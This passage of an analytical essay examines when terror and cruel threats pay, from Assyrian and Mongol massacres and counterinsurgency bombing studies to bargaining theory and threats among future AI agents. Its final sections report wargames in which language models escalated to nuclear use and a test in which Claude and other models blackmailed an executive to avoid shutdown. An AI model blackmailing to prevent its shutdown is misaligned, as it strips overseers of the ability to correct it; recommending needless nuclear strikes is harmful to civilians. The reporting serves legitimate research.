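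Terror works as a strategy only if the victims know what the army wants and believe that doing it will spare them, because people who expect to die either way have no reason to comply. The two sides' interests also can't be completely opposed. Schelling argued that if a conqueror enjoyed his victims' pain more than anything they could give him, he would keep hurting them. A known sadist would therefore struggle to coerce anyone, because nobody could trust him to stop.

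One of Schelling's examples comes from Herodotus. Persian commanders told their envoys to promise the rebel cities of Ionia, on the coast of what is now Turkey, that the Persians would spare their houses and temples if they abandoned their allies. If a city refused, the envoys had to warn it explicitly that the Persians would enslave its people, castrate the boys, deport the girls to Bactria, and take its land. Herodotus reports that the Persians later carried out much of what they had threatened.

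In another example, from the Greek soldier Xenophon, a commander burned some villages to the ground to frighten the neighbouring tribes. He then sent prisoners into the hills to tell the people hiding there that he would burn their homes and crops too unless they came down and submitted. (Schelling calls this commander a Persian, but he was Seuthes, a Thracian prince.)

Threats are most successful when nobody has to carry them out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, though Schelling thought the threat of violence made the Danes submit. A list of massacres therefore leaves out the places where terror worked at once and includes many where the first threat failed.

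### Becker on rare but severe punishment

Schelling's argument explains why a ruler might hurt people, but not how badly he should do it. An answer comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who treated crime as an ordinary choice. Suppose a crime brings a person $Y$, and with probability $p$ a court convicts him and imposes a punishment as bad for him as losing $f$. His expected utility is

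$$p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $U$ measures how much he values a given amount. He commits the crime if this exceeds what he could get by spending his time in some other way. If he is indifferent to risk, the only thing about the punishment that matters to him is its average size, $pf$.

Society, in Becker's model, tries to minimise its total loss,

$$L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b\,p f\,O.$$

Here $O$ is the number of crimes, $D$ the damage they do, and $C$ the cost of police and courts. The last term is the cost of the punishments. If the government halves $p$ and doubles $f$, people who are indifferent to risk will commit as many crimes as before. The first and last terms don't change but $C$ falls, so the cheapest policy is to catch only a tiny fraction of offenders and punish them very severely.

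Suppose a king can patrol his roads well enough to catch half of all robbers and fine each of them 20 silver coins. Or he can catch one robber in fifty and give him a punishment as bad as losing 500 coins. The average penalty is 10 coins in both cases, but the second policy needs far fewer patrols.

The king's choice of punishment depends on whose losses he counts. Becker included the offender's suffering in the cost to society. The number $b$ is the total cost of a punishment divided by its cost to the offender. It is about 0 for a fine, because somebody else receives the money. For prison it is well above 1, because others pay for guards and buildings. For torture it is close to 1, because nearly all of the cost falls on the victim. A ruler who doesn't care about the victim counts only the rest, $b - 1$, which is close to zero for torture. He profits from a fine, but he can't fine people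 who own nothing. Becker doesn't draw this conclusion, but it fits slaveholders well, because their slaves had no property to take and did no work in prison.

Becker also described conditions in which extreme severity is not the best policy. If offenders like taking risks, a higher chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the penalty. Early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that this was usually true. Juries may also refuse to convict when the penalty is very harsh. Becker noted that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, where criminals were seldom caught, the law threatened death even for lesser crimes, but the authorities seldom executed people for them.

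The economist George Stigler stressed marginal deterrence, the principle that worse crimes need worse penalties. If a thief will lose his hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. Similarly, a rebel who expects to die under torture whatever he does has no reason to surrender early or spare his prisoners.

### A conqueror and ten cities

A simple calculation combines the two arguments. A conqueror faces ten cities, and besieging a city costs him 10. The first city resists and he takes it. He could now rule it and collect tribute, or he could destroy it, which would cost him another 25 in effort and lost tribute. If he spares it, each of the other nine has a 0.2 chance of surrendering without a siege. If he destroys it, the chance rises to 0.7, and he can expect to save

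$$9 \times (0.7 - 0.2) \times 10 = 45.$$

His net gain from the destruction is 20, but it depends on how many cities are left to frighten. With five left he would only break even, and he would gain nothing by destroying the tenth.

Now suppose he also destroys cities that surrender. The others soon learn that opening the gates won't save them, and their chance of surrendering falls back to 0.2. Destroying the first city has then cost him 25 and saved him nothing. If the chance falls to zero, he also has to pay for sieges he would otherwise have avoided, which cost another 18 on average. On top of this, he loses the tribute of every city that surrendered.

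The plan is also less profitable if one example isn't enough. With a 0.7 chance of surrender, an average of 2.7 of the nine cities will still resist. If he has to destroy each of these as well to keep the others afraid, that costs him a further 67.5, and the whole policy loses 47.5. It would pay only if more than about 85% of the later cities surrendered. (Whether a rational agent would go on carrying out such threats is a question for bargaining theory.)

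The conqueror, like the overseer with his cotton pickers, leaves his victims' pain out of his accounts.

### Assyria, the Mongols and Rome

The kings of Assyria, in what is now northern Iraq, left the most explicit early record of exemplary cruelty. Ashurnasirpal II, who reigned from 883 to 859 BC, wrote that he had flayed rebel nobles and draped their skins over a pile in front of the city gate. He also wrote that after taking another city he cut off the hands, noses or ears of some captives, blinded others, and burned adolescent boys and girls. In 1918 the historian A. T. Olmstead called this "calculated frightfulness".

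There are good reasons to doubt the details. The king was boasting, partly to the gods and to later kings, in temple inscriptions that few people could read. Assyrian numbers could also grow over time. His son Shalmaneser III claimed to have killed 14,000 enemies at the battle of Qarqar in 853 BC, but later inscriptions gave the number as 20,500, 25,000 and 29,000. Still, if the king exaggerated his cruelty, he evidently thought a cruel reputation was worth having.

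It is harder to say whether the reputation helped, because nobody knows how often Assyria's subjects would have rebelled under milder kings. Ashurnasirpal reported that frightened rulers brought him tribute, and Assyria remained powerful for more than two centuries after him. But its subjects kept rebelling. King Sennacherib destroyed Babylon in 689 BC, and within forty years the rebuilt city was at war with Assyria again. In 612 BC the Babylonians helped destroy Nineveh, the Assyrian capital.

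The Mongols are the best-known example of conquerors who offered a choice between surrender and destruction. In a story Schelling takes from a general history of warfare, Genghis Khan at first exterminated defeated enemies because he thought they could never become friends. He later discovered that he could drive captives ahead of his army, so that a city's defenders would have to kill women, children and old men first.

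Herat, in present-day Afghanistan, fits the idea of a bargain. When it surrendered in 1221, the Mongols killed the garrison but spared most of the townspeople. The city rebelled after news of a Mongol defeat, and the Mongols returned and destroyed it. But Merv, in present-day Turkmenistan, also surrendered in 1221, and the Mongols killed most of its people anyway, according to the Persian historian Juvayni. If other cities knew this, it should have made them less willing to surrender, as in the second version of the calculation.

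Juvayni, who worked for the Mongols and wrote about forty years after the massacre at Merv, says that a group of survivors spent thirteen days and nights counting the dead and reached more than 1.3 million. That is more than one body a second without a pause. Another chronicler, Ibn al-Athir, gave 700,000, which is also hard to believe for a medieval city. Exaggerated rumours helped the Mongols, since a city that believed them would be as frightened as if they were true.

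Spartacus led an army of escaped slaves against Rome from 73 to 71 BC. The Roman general Crassus defeated them and crucified 6,000 prisoners along the road from Capua to Rome. The road was nearly 200 kilometres long, so a traveller would have passed a cross about every 33 metres. The figure of 6,000 comes from Appian, who wrote some two hundred years later, and Plutarch's account of the war doesn't mention the crucifixions. If Appian is right, Crassus chose the busiest road in Italy because other slaves would see the crosses there.

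No slave revolt on that scale happened in Italy again, so the punishment may have worked. But after a slave war in Sicily ended around 132 BC, the Romans had tortured captured rebels and thrown them off a cliff, and another slave war began there less than thirty years later. Crassus had also shown that the legions could destroy a slave army, which alone could have discouraged another revolt.

### Public punishment in slave societies

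Slaveholders in the Americas used similar methods. By common estimates, planters and soldiers killed or executed nearly a hundred people after a revolt near New Orleans in 1811. They put many of the heads on poles along the Mississippi. After Tacky's Revolt in Jamaica in 1760, the authorities burned some rebels alive and hung others in chains, where they took days to die. The planter and historian Bryan Edwards described these deaths in detail.

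When a court executed a slave, the owner lost a valuable worker, but every planter in the area benefited if the death frightened other slaves. Owners therefore had reason to hide rebels from the courts. Virginia and several other colonies dealt with this by using public funds to pay owners for executed slaves. Their lawmakers seem to have treated terror as a public service that no single owner would pay for. They would have had little reason to design such a scheme if they simply enjoyed cruelty.

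Terror did not reliably deter revolt. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people joined another revolt at the end of 1831, though everyone on the island knew how the authorities punished rebels. The rebels killed about 14 white people. The authorities executed more than 300 people and killed many others in the fighting. The planters had assumed that the punishments would influence only the enslaved population, but reports of the repression also shocked the British public, including voters, and strengthened the campaign against slavery. Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833.

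But major revolts are the cases in which terror failed. Slavery lasted in Jamaica for well over three centuries under Spain and Britain, and most enslaved people worked on most days. Fear of the whip was certainly part of the reason, along with armed patrols, the difficulty of escape, and family ties. Historians can't separate these causes, because no slave society gave up punishment while keeping everything else the same.

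### Selective and indiscriminate violence

Political scientists have tried to measure the effects of terror in modern civil wars, where the records are much better. Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), distinguished selective violence, which targets individuals suspected of helping the enemy, from indiscriminate violence, which targets people because of where they live or what group they belong to. He argued that selective violence is effective for controlling a population and that indiscriminate violence usually backfires.

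A small change to Becker's model shows why. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the army hurts a person who helps the rebels, and $p_0$ the chance that it hurts somebody who doesn't. A person who is indifferent to risk will be deterred by

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times f.$$

If informers tell the army whom to arrest, the chance of being harmed by the army might be 0.30 for people who help the rebels ($p_1$) and 0.02 for people who don't ($p_0$), and a harsher punishment will frighten people out of helping. If the army shells the whole village, both chances might be 0.20, and making the shelling deadlier won't create a difference between them. If rebels warn their supporters and give them somewhere to hide, $p_1$ could even be lower than $p_0$, which would make joining the rebels the safer choice.

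Siroky and Dzutsati write that scholars and strategists generally accept that selective violence works better than violence against whole groups. Kalyvas's review covered over a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which violence against whole groups provoked more resistance, but he admitted that this part of his conclusion did not rest on systematic research. He also collected village records from the Argolid, a region of Greece, during the German occupation and its aftermath. He used them to test his predictions about where selective killings would happen, not what those killings achieved.

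*Draining the Sea*, by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay (2004), concludes that regimes often use mass killing as a calculated strategy in guerrilla wars because guerrillas depend on civilians for food, shelter and information. The study covers wars between 1945 and 2000 and defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 non-combatants within five years. Mass killing was significantly more common in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Within guerrilla wars, it was more likely when the rebels had strong popular support or posed a serious military threat.

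This is evidence about motives, because if governments killed mainly out of hatred, the killing should depend less on how the rebels get their supplies. But the evidence doesn't show that the strategy worked. Simply comparing winners and losers wouldn't show that either, because governments that resort to mass killing are often already losing. They could lose more often than others even if the killing helped them.

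### Shelling in Chechnya

The strongest evidence that indiscriminate violence can work comes from Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), a study of 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and damaged or destroyed at least 583 buildings.

Lyall needed to compare villages that were alike except for the shelling. Most of the fire came from a base at Shali, where the gunners followed a doctrine of firing at random times to disrupt rebel movement. He attributed most of the rest, from a base at Khankala, to drunken soldiers and accidents. If the choice of village was close to random, the villages that weren't shelled show what would have happened without shelling. Lyall also matched each strike with a similar village that wasn't shelled, using population, poverty, altitude, earlier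 rebel attacks and other factors. He then counted rebel attacks in both villages for 90 days before and after the strike.

| Average rebel attacks per village | 90 days before | 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell in both groups, but by about 0.51 more in the shelled villages, or 24% of the earlier level. Lyall estimated that the strikes together prevented about 81 attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136, and saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and their Chechen allies. At least three or four villagers died for each soldier saved, but a commander who counted only his own side's losses could still call the shelling a success.

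A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that the shelling was random and thought the study lacked a theory to explain the result. Lyall does propose two mechanisms. Shelling can disrupt the rebels' supplies, and villagers may blame the rebels for bringing it on them and press them to stop. But the second is hard to reconcile with random fire. If a drunken gunner is as likely to hit a quiet village as a rebellious one, villagers can't protect themselves by restraining the rebels. They would try only if they believed, perhaps wrongly, that the shelling was a response to rebel activity. The first mechanism doesn't depend on fear, so some of the drop in attacks may be due to brute force rather than terror.

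The study also can't show what happened after 90 days. Chechens who lost relatives might have taken revenge later or somewhere else. Lyall thought movement between villages was limited, because most rebel groups were local and rarely carried out joint raids.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found the opposite. They combined American records of air strikes with military advisers' ratings of more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. The ratings ran from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents). They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air strike hit within two kilometres of its centre.

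American aircraft mostly bombed places that the Viet Cong already held, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would be misleading. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had the same rating in July, some of which the Americans bombed in September. The table adds together the two levels of Viet Cong control in December.

| Rating in July | Viet Cong control in December, not bombed | Viet Cong control in December, bombed |
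|---|---|---|
| Moderate government control | 3% | 8% |
| Contested | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate Viet Cong control | 50% | 61% |
| Full Viet Cong control | 84% | 92% |

In every row, the Viet Cong did better where bombs had fallen, though the gap among contested hamlets could be chance. The Americans bombed only ten of the hamlets that the government fully controlled, which is too few to tell us much. When Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with others of similar size, wealth, terrain and surrounding control, they found that bombing raised the chance that a contested hamlet would end up under Viet Cong control by about 9 percentage points.

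They also tried to isolate the effect of bombing with a statistical method that used the July and August ratings to predict where bombs would fall. One version implies that bombing moved a hamlet 9 points towards the Viet Cong, which is impossible on a scale where the largest move is 4. The method also adjusts for existing control using the September rating, which may have missed some Viet Cong strength that showed up in the earlier ratings. The matched comparison is a better guide to the size of the effect.

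Dell and Querubin later found a more convincing way to separate cause from effect. The American military chose targets partly with an algorithm that rounded scores, so two nearly identical hamlets could be rounded differently and get different amounts of bombing. They found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions, one where the strategy relied on overwhelming firepower and one where it put more effort into winning people over. The firepower strategy probably led to more attacks and worse attitudes towards the United States.

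The Vietnamese evidence is stronger than the Chechen evidence because two different methods support it, one of which is close to a natural experiment. But both results could be right. Kocher and colleagues suggest that small Chechen groups, each rooted in its own village, were easier for neighbours to influence than the Viet Cong, who had a party hierarchy and support from the North. The two studies also measured different things. A village with few rebel attacks may have turned against the rebels, or be so firmly under their control that they don't need to attack anyone there.

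### When terror paid, and how to tell it from rage

Terror had the best chance of working when the victims could obey, knew how to, and had good reason to think obedience would save them. The perpetrator also had to be much stronger than anyone who might protect them, and there had to be many other people to frighten. Herat met most of these conditions when it first surrendered. A Vietnamese farmer usually didn't, because he couldn't make the Viet Cong leave his hamlet and would be bombed whether or not he supported them.

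People may commit the same kind of atrocity for different reasons, so the death toll is weak evidence of whether it was strategic. The way the perpetrators treat people who surrender is better evidence. A strategist has a reason to offer terms in advance and keep them, while an angry army may kill people who have already surrendered. Publicity can also be evidence of strategy. In Serbia in 1941, the German army announced that it would shoot 100 hostages for every German soldier killed, because the threat could work only if people knew about it. The Nazi regime tried to hide its death camps from the people it was sending there, whom it meant to exterminate rather than use as a warning to others.

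Rage tends to follow soon after danger. When the Crusaders took Jerusalem in 1099, they slaughtered people in a rage and, as Schelling observed, burned things they might have carried away if they had stopped to think. He mentions a similar massacre when Alexander the Great took Tyre after a painful siege. Such episodes should count for less as evidence about future agents if those agents will be calmer or better disciplined, since destroying one's own plunder is a mistake even by selfish standards.

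But a calm commander can use other people's rage. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the king warns the town of Harfleur to surrender while he can still control his soldiers. Hitler made a similar threat to the Austrian chancellor in 1938, saying that once his followers marched in, not even he could stop their revenge. Such threats are more believable when the soldiers are angry, so the leader has a reason to encourage their anger. A more rational leader would have the same reason.

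Better monitoring could let rulers punish less while controlling people more firmly, much as it does for employers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. A ruler who could easily watch everyone would have less need of Becker's rare but extreme penalties, and less reason to bomb a village to reach a few rebels. But he would also avoid the main weakness of terror in Vietnam, because he could punish only the people who disobeyed.

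## Whether fully rational agents would carry out cruel threats

With better monitoring, a ruler would know whom to punish, but he would still have to hurt somebody each time a threat failed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to carry out threats rarely, because doing so leaves both sides worse off. Two agents who knew each other's strength and could make binding deals should therefore settle beforehand. If this is right, the threats carried out in the past mostly resulted from bad bargaining, and agents who bargain better would carry out fewer.

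### Fearon's bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who know that war is costly still fight. He thought a common answer, that each side expects to gain more than it loses, did not explain this. However large the expected gains, both sides would do better to agree on the same outcome without fighting, unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake.

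Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, and $x$ is A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability $p$, and the war costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. Fighting is then worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer a peaceful split whenever

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

This bargaining range is as wide as the two costs added together, so it exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players are dividing \$100. Either can start a war that costs each player \$20 and gives each a 50% chance of the whole sum. War is worth \$30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than \$30 to war.

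The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war can heavily favor one side. If A and B are fighting over \$100, and A would win 95% of the time at a cost of only \$2, A won't accept less than \$93. Similarly, a slaveholder may never need to whip a slave who has no way to escape, but she will still work for him until she dies. Perfect bargaining would prevent the suffering caused by carrying out threats, but the terms of the settlement could still be cruel.

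### Private information, broken promises and indivisible stakes

Fearon identified two main reasons rational leaders might fail to reach a deal. One is that each side knows things about its strength or resolve that it has reason to misrepresent.

Suppose that in the \$100 example, A makes a single offer but doesn't know how much a war would cost B. B will accept no less than \$30 if war would cost it \$20, but as little as \$10 if war would cost it \$40. A could ask for \$70, which B would accept either way. But if A is 80% sure that war would cost B \$40, it does better by asking for \$90, which gets it \$90 four times out of five and a war worth \$30 the other time, for an average of \$78. Given what A knows, its best choice therefore carries a one-in-five risk of war. B can't solve the problem by announcing that war would cost it only \$20, because it would say the same thing if the cost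 were \$40.

The other reason is that one side can't trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose the two states divide \$100 this year and another \$100 next year, a war costs each side \$20, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win 90% of the time this year but only 30% next year, because B is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth \$160 to A (90% of \$200, minus \$20) and nothing to B, so both would prefer a deal that gives A \$170 and B \$30. But A could get at most \$100 of its share this year, and next year B would fight rather than hand over more than \$50. A can therefore expect at most \$150 from peace, so it attacks.

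Fearon also considered stakes that can't be divided, such as a throne or a holy site. He doubted that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can compensate each other with money or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible. But whoever loses the lottery may fight anyway, so this is also a commitment problem.

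The ability to commit can do harm as well as good. Carrying out a threat after the target has refused usually gains the threatener nothing, so a target who knows this can ignore the threat. But an agent that could bind itself to peace treaties could probably also bind itself to carry out threats.

### Why a conqueror might burn a city anyway

In the earlier calculation, a conqueror destroyed one city to frighten nine others. The economist Reinhard Selten (1978) found a problem with this kind of plan in *The Chain Store Paradox*. His example was a chain of shops that threatens a price war against any rival who opens in one of its towns, but the argument also applies to the conqueror. When he reaches the tenth city, there is nobody left to frighten, so he has no reason to accept the losses involved in destroying it. The people of the ninth city know that the tenth will therefore resist whatever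 happens to them. Destroying the ninth city would frighten nobody into surrender, so its people can resist too. By the same reasoning, every city back to the first can safely ignore his threat.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about the conqueror's motives changes the result. Suppose the cities think there is a slight chance that he destroys anyone who resists, even against his own interests, perhaps because he enjoys it. A calculating conqueror then has a reason to act as if he enjoys it, because sparing a city that resisted would reveal that he is calculating.

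Suppose a city loses as much if he destroys it as it gains if it resists and he spares it. The last city submits only if it thinks the chance that he is really cruel is above 1/2. The threshold falls to 1/4 with two cities left, 1/8 with three, and 1/1,024 with ten. So if he faces thirty cities and they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is really cruel, the first 21 will submit. This assumes that he gains more from each surrender than he loses by destroying a city. If an early city resists by mistake, he destroys it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar model in the same year.

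The model is a problem for arguments that rely on sadists being rare, because even a very small chance of meeting a real sadist makes it worthwhile for conquerors who take no pleasure in cruelty to make an example of a city. But the model also shows that a reputation for cruelty depends on ignorance. If the cities could read the conqueror's mind, they would know he was bluffing, and he would gain nothing by destroying any of them.

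### Why benevolent agents are easy to threaten

In a war over land, harm to the target is a side effect of the attacker's attempt to take the land. A threatener can instead choose to threaten whatever harm the target most wants to prevent. If the target is benevolent, that will often be the suffering of others.

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives them to her or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

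Suppose, for illustration, that Alice can create a million suffering minds with \$1,000 worth of computing, and that Bob would pay one cent to prevent each of them. He would pay up to \$10,000 to prevent them all. If he cared ten times as much, she could demand up to \$100,000 for the same threat. If he cared about nobody else, she would get nothing. Making most future agents kinder would therefore make this kind of threat more profitable for the rest.

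Military defences might not help Bob. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if defence became much easier than attack, communities could ignore competitive pressure from outside. But Alice can create the suffering minds on her own territory, and Bob would have to invade to stop her.

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the problem because they hope that groups with different values will trade. For example, one group might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a group that cares more about them. Threats could ruin such arrangements even if people rarely carried them out. Suppose 99% of resources produce good things and 1% go to carrying out threats, and each unit used on a threat does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good. The harm would then slightly outweigh the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a small but meaningful rate of executed threats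 would make a mostly great future unlikely on most of the moral views they consider. The clearest exception is a view on which there is a limit to how good the future can be, bad things don't count much more than good ones, and enough good can make up for the bad.

They also point out that people with the best values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. A legal system might prevent this, but they aren't sure that all the groups would agree to one or that it would last. They say they haven't looked deeply into threats, and that researchers publish little on the subject because spreading the ideas could encourage people to use them. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill says the prospect of compromise makes the expected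 value of the future comfortably more than 1% of what it could be. This estimate sets aside s-risks, which he calls "a big caveat".

### What more capable agents could do about threats

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies Fearon's ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. Some methods that could help such systems keep threats from being carried out are much harder for humans to use.

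One way to avoid war is to disclose private information in a way that the other side can check. In the example where A didn't know what war would cost B, if the cost were only \$20 and B could prove it, B would do so to get a better offer. If B stayed silent, A could infer that the cost was \$40. Either way, A would know what to ask for, and there would be no war. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that AGIs could let others inspect copies of them. If full disclosure would reveal a weakness, the copies could inspect each other and report only what the two sides need to reach a deal. To make promises binding, two AGIs could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

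These methods require agents that others can understand. Clifton thinks early AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design transparent successors, or may avoid spending time on transparency for fear of falling behind a rival. Even in the far future, predicting how willing a whole civilisation is to fight might take an enormous simulation. Making commitments only somewhat more credible could also lead agents to make more threats and carry out more of them.

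A benevolent agent could refuse to give in to any threat. A threatener who knows this has nothing to gain from threatening it. But the agent has to refuse very reliably. Suppose Alice gains 10 if Bob gives in to a threat, and loses 1 if he refuses and she carries it out. If Bob gives in only one time in ten, she still gains 0.1 per threat on average, so she keeps threatening him and carries out nine threats in every ten. A target who almost always refuses could therefore see more threats carried out than one who always gives in. Refusal also fails against a threatener who committed itself before learning about the policy, and Bob may find it very hard to keep refusing while others suffer for it.

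*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) proposes that an agent add a harmless "surrogate" goal to its existing ones and care about it enough that a threatener will target it instead. This method doesn't depend on the agent refusing threats. In the version Clifton describes, an AI system treats a threat to simulate clouds as it would a threat against what its overseer cares about. If bargaining fails, the threatener simulates clouds and nobody suffers.

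A surrogate goal works only if Alice knows about it and believes that the AI system will respond to it as strongly as to its old goals. Making threats about clouds must also take no more of her resources than threatening suffering. If the system gives in more easily over clouds, it will attract more threats and lose more resources. If it gives in less easily, she will go back to threatening suffering. A surrogate goal also can't redirect someone who wants the suffering itself.

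Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) developed a related idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. They call it "safe" if this holds however the parties would have bargained. Suppose two countries each send an AI negotiator, and there will be a war if both negotiators hold out. Before the talks, the countries agree to replace war with a harmless stalemate, and each tells its negotiator to treat the stalemate as if it were as bad as war. The negotiators then bargain exactly as they would have, but if they both hold out, the result is the stalemate instead of a war.

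The two countries don't have to agree on who should get what, which is often the hardest part, but each needs to check the other's instructions and trust that neither negotiator will become bolder because the stalemate is harmless. As Clifton notes, this version relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose, so the agents who most need it may not be able to use it.

### Races to commit first

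Agents who can commit perfectly could still fight if they made incompatible commitments. Suppose two agents must divide \$100, and each commits to a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to more than \$100, they fight and both get nothing. Each agent thinks the other is equally likely to demand \$30 or \$70. Demanding \$30 guarantees \$30, but demanding \$70 brings in \$35 on average, so both agents demand \$70 and fight.

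An agent that sees its rival's commitment before making its own will usually give way, so each has a reason to commit first, which creates a commitment race. An agent may lose the race if it stops to think about what would be fair or what its rival might already have done, but if it doesn't stop to think, it could commit itself to something terrible. In Clifton's view, better disclosure and more credible commitments don't solve this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Conditional commitments could help. For example, two agents could each promise in advance that if their demands clash, they will bargain again before anyone gets hurt.

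One of the agents might also lose nothing from conflict. A spiteful agent gains from its rival's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept less than it wanted. Clifton thinks extreme cases are unlikely, but milder spite would still make an agent less averse to fighting and a deal harder to find. Such spite could arise in training if developers keep the AI systems that score best relative to their opponents, since a system can improve its relative score by harming the others.

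Past threats should therefore count for somewhat less if future agents can inspect each other and make binding promises, especially threats that failed because each side misjudged the other. The massacre of people who didn't believe a conqueror would carry out his threat is probably one example. But expecting agents to be rational isn't enough to justify this discount, because every failure described here can happen to agents who choose the best available option given what they know.

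### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to study how AI systems behave in conflicts by giving language models roles in invented crises. An early wargame lasted 14 simulated days and let the models choose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

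Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players predicted the other's action, announced an intention and chose their own action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

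Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts and threats to actual strikes. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. At most, they returned to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of their choices. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models, but in games with one it was much more willing to use nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, though, so Payne couldn't fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other details.

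Some of the headline numbers need care. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Payne explains this, but *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the totals for each model still include the accidents. Payne also gives the same figure, 95%, for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and the share in which somebody used tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for signals and threats.

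The games are also a poor test of the optimistic argument, because the players' announcements didn't bind them and the players couldn't inspect each other. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the reckless play may have been the models playing that role faithfully.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed the bargaining. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a country that couldn't retaliate. In one scenario, the model's side was certain to win without a nuclear strike. The table shows how often some of the models launched one, in 30 runs per language.

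| Model | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

In the prompt, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Many of the launches may therefore show only that a model was playing the game it was given. But a model that launches under these conditions is still treating the people left out of the prompt as if they didn't matter.

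Small changes to the instructions also changed the results a lot. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, the launch rate in this scenario rose from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt but instructions to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. A preference that depends this much on the language of reasoning is weak evidence of what a fully rational agent would want. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO wargame about the Arctic, also warns that AI-played states can be so calculating that they underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility.

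The AI company Anthropic tested blackmail more directly in 2025. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's description of the test, which gave its model Claude control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to tell his wife and superiors about the affair. Anthropic then ran a version of the test on models from several companies and reported blackmail in 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

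Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way for the model to avoid being shut down, and said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that the model wasn't simply responding to an obvious test, though what it wrote about the situation may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

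## Whether reason and reflection lead every agent to kindness

An agent that bargains well can still torture somebody if its goals give no weight to the victim's pain. Defenders of the discount can answer that future agents will have better goals as well as better methods. Moral convergence is the claim that agents who reason well enough will arrive at the same moral views and act on them. If this is true, most historical cruelty came from people who hadn't thought hard enough, and it is weak evidence about how agents who reason better will behave.

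### The steps from moral truth to kind behaviour

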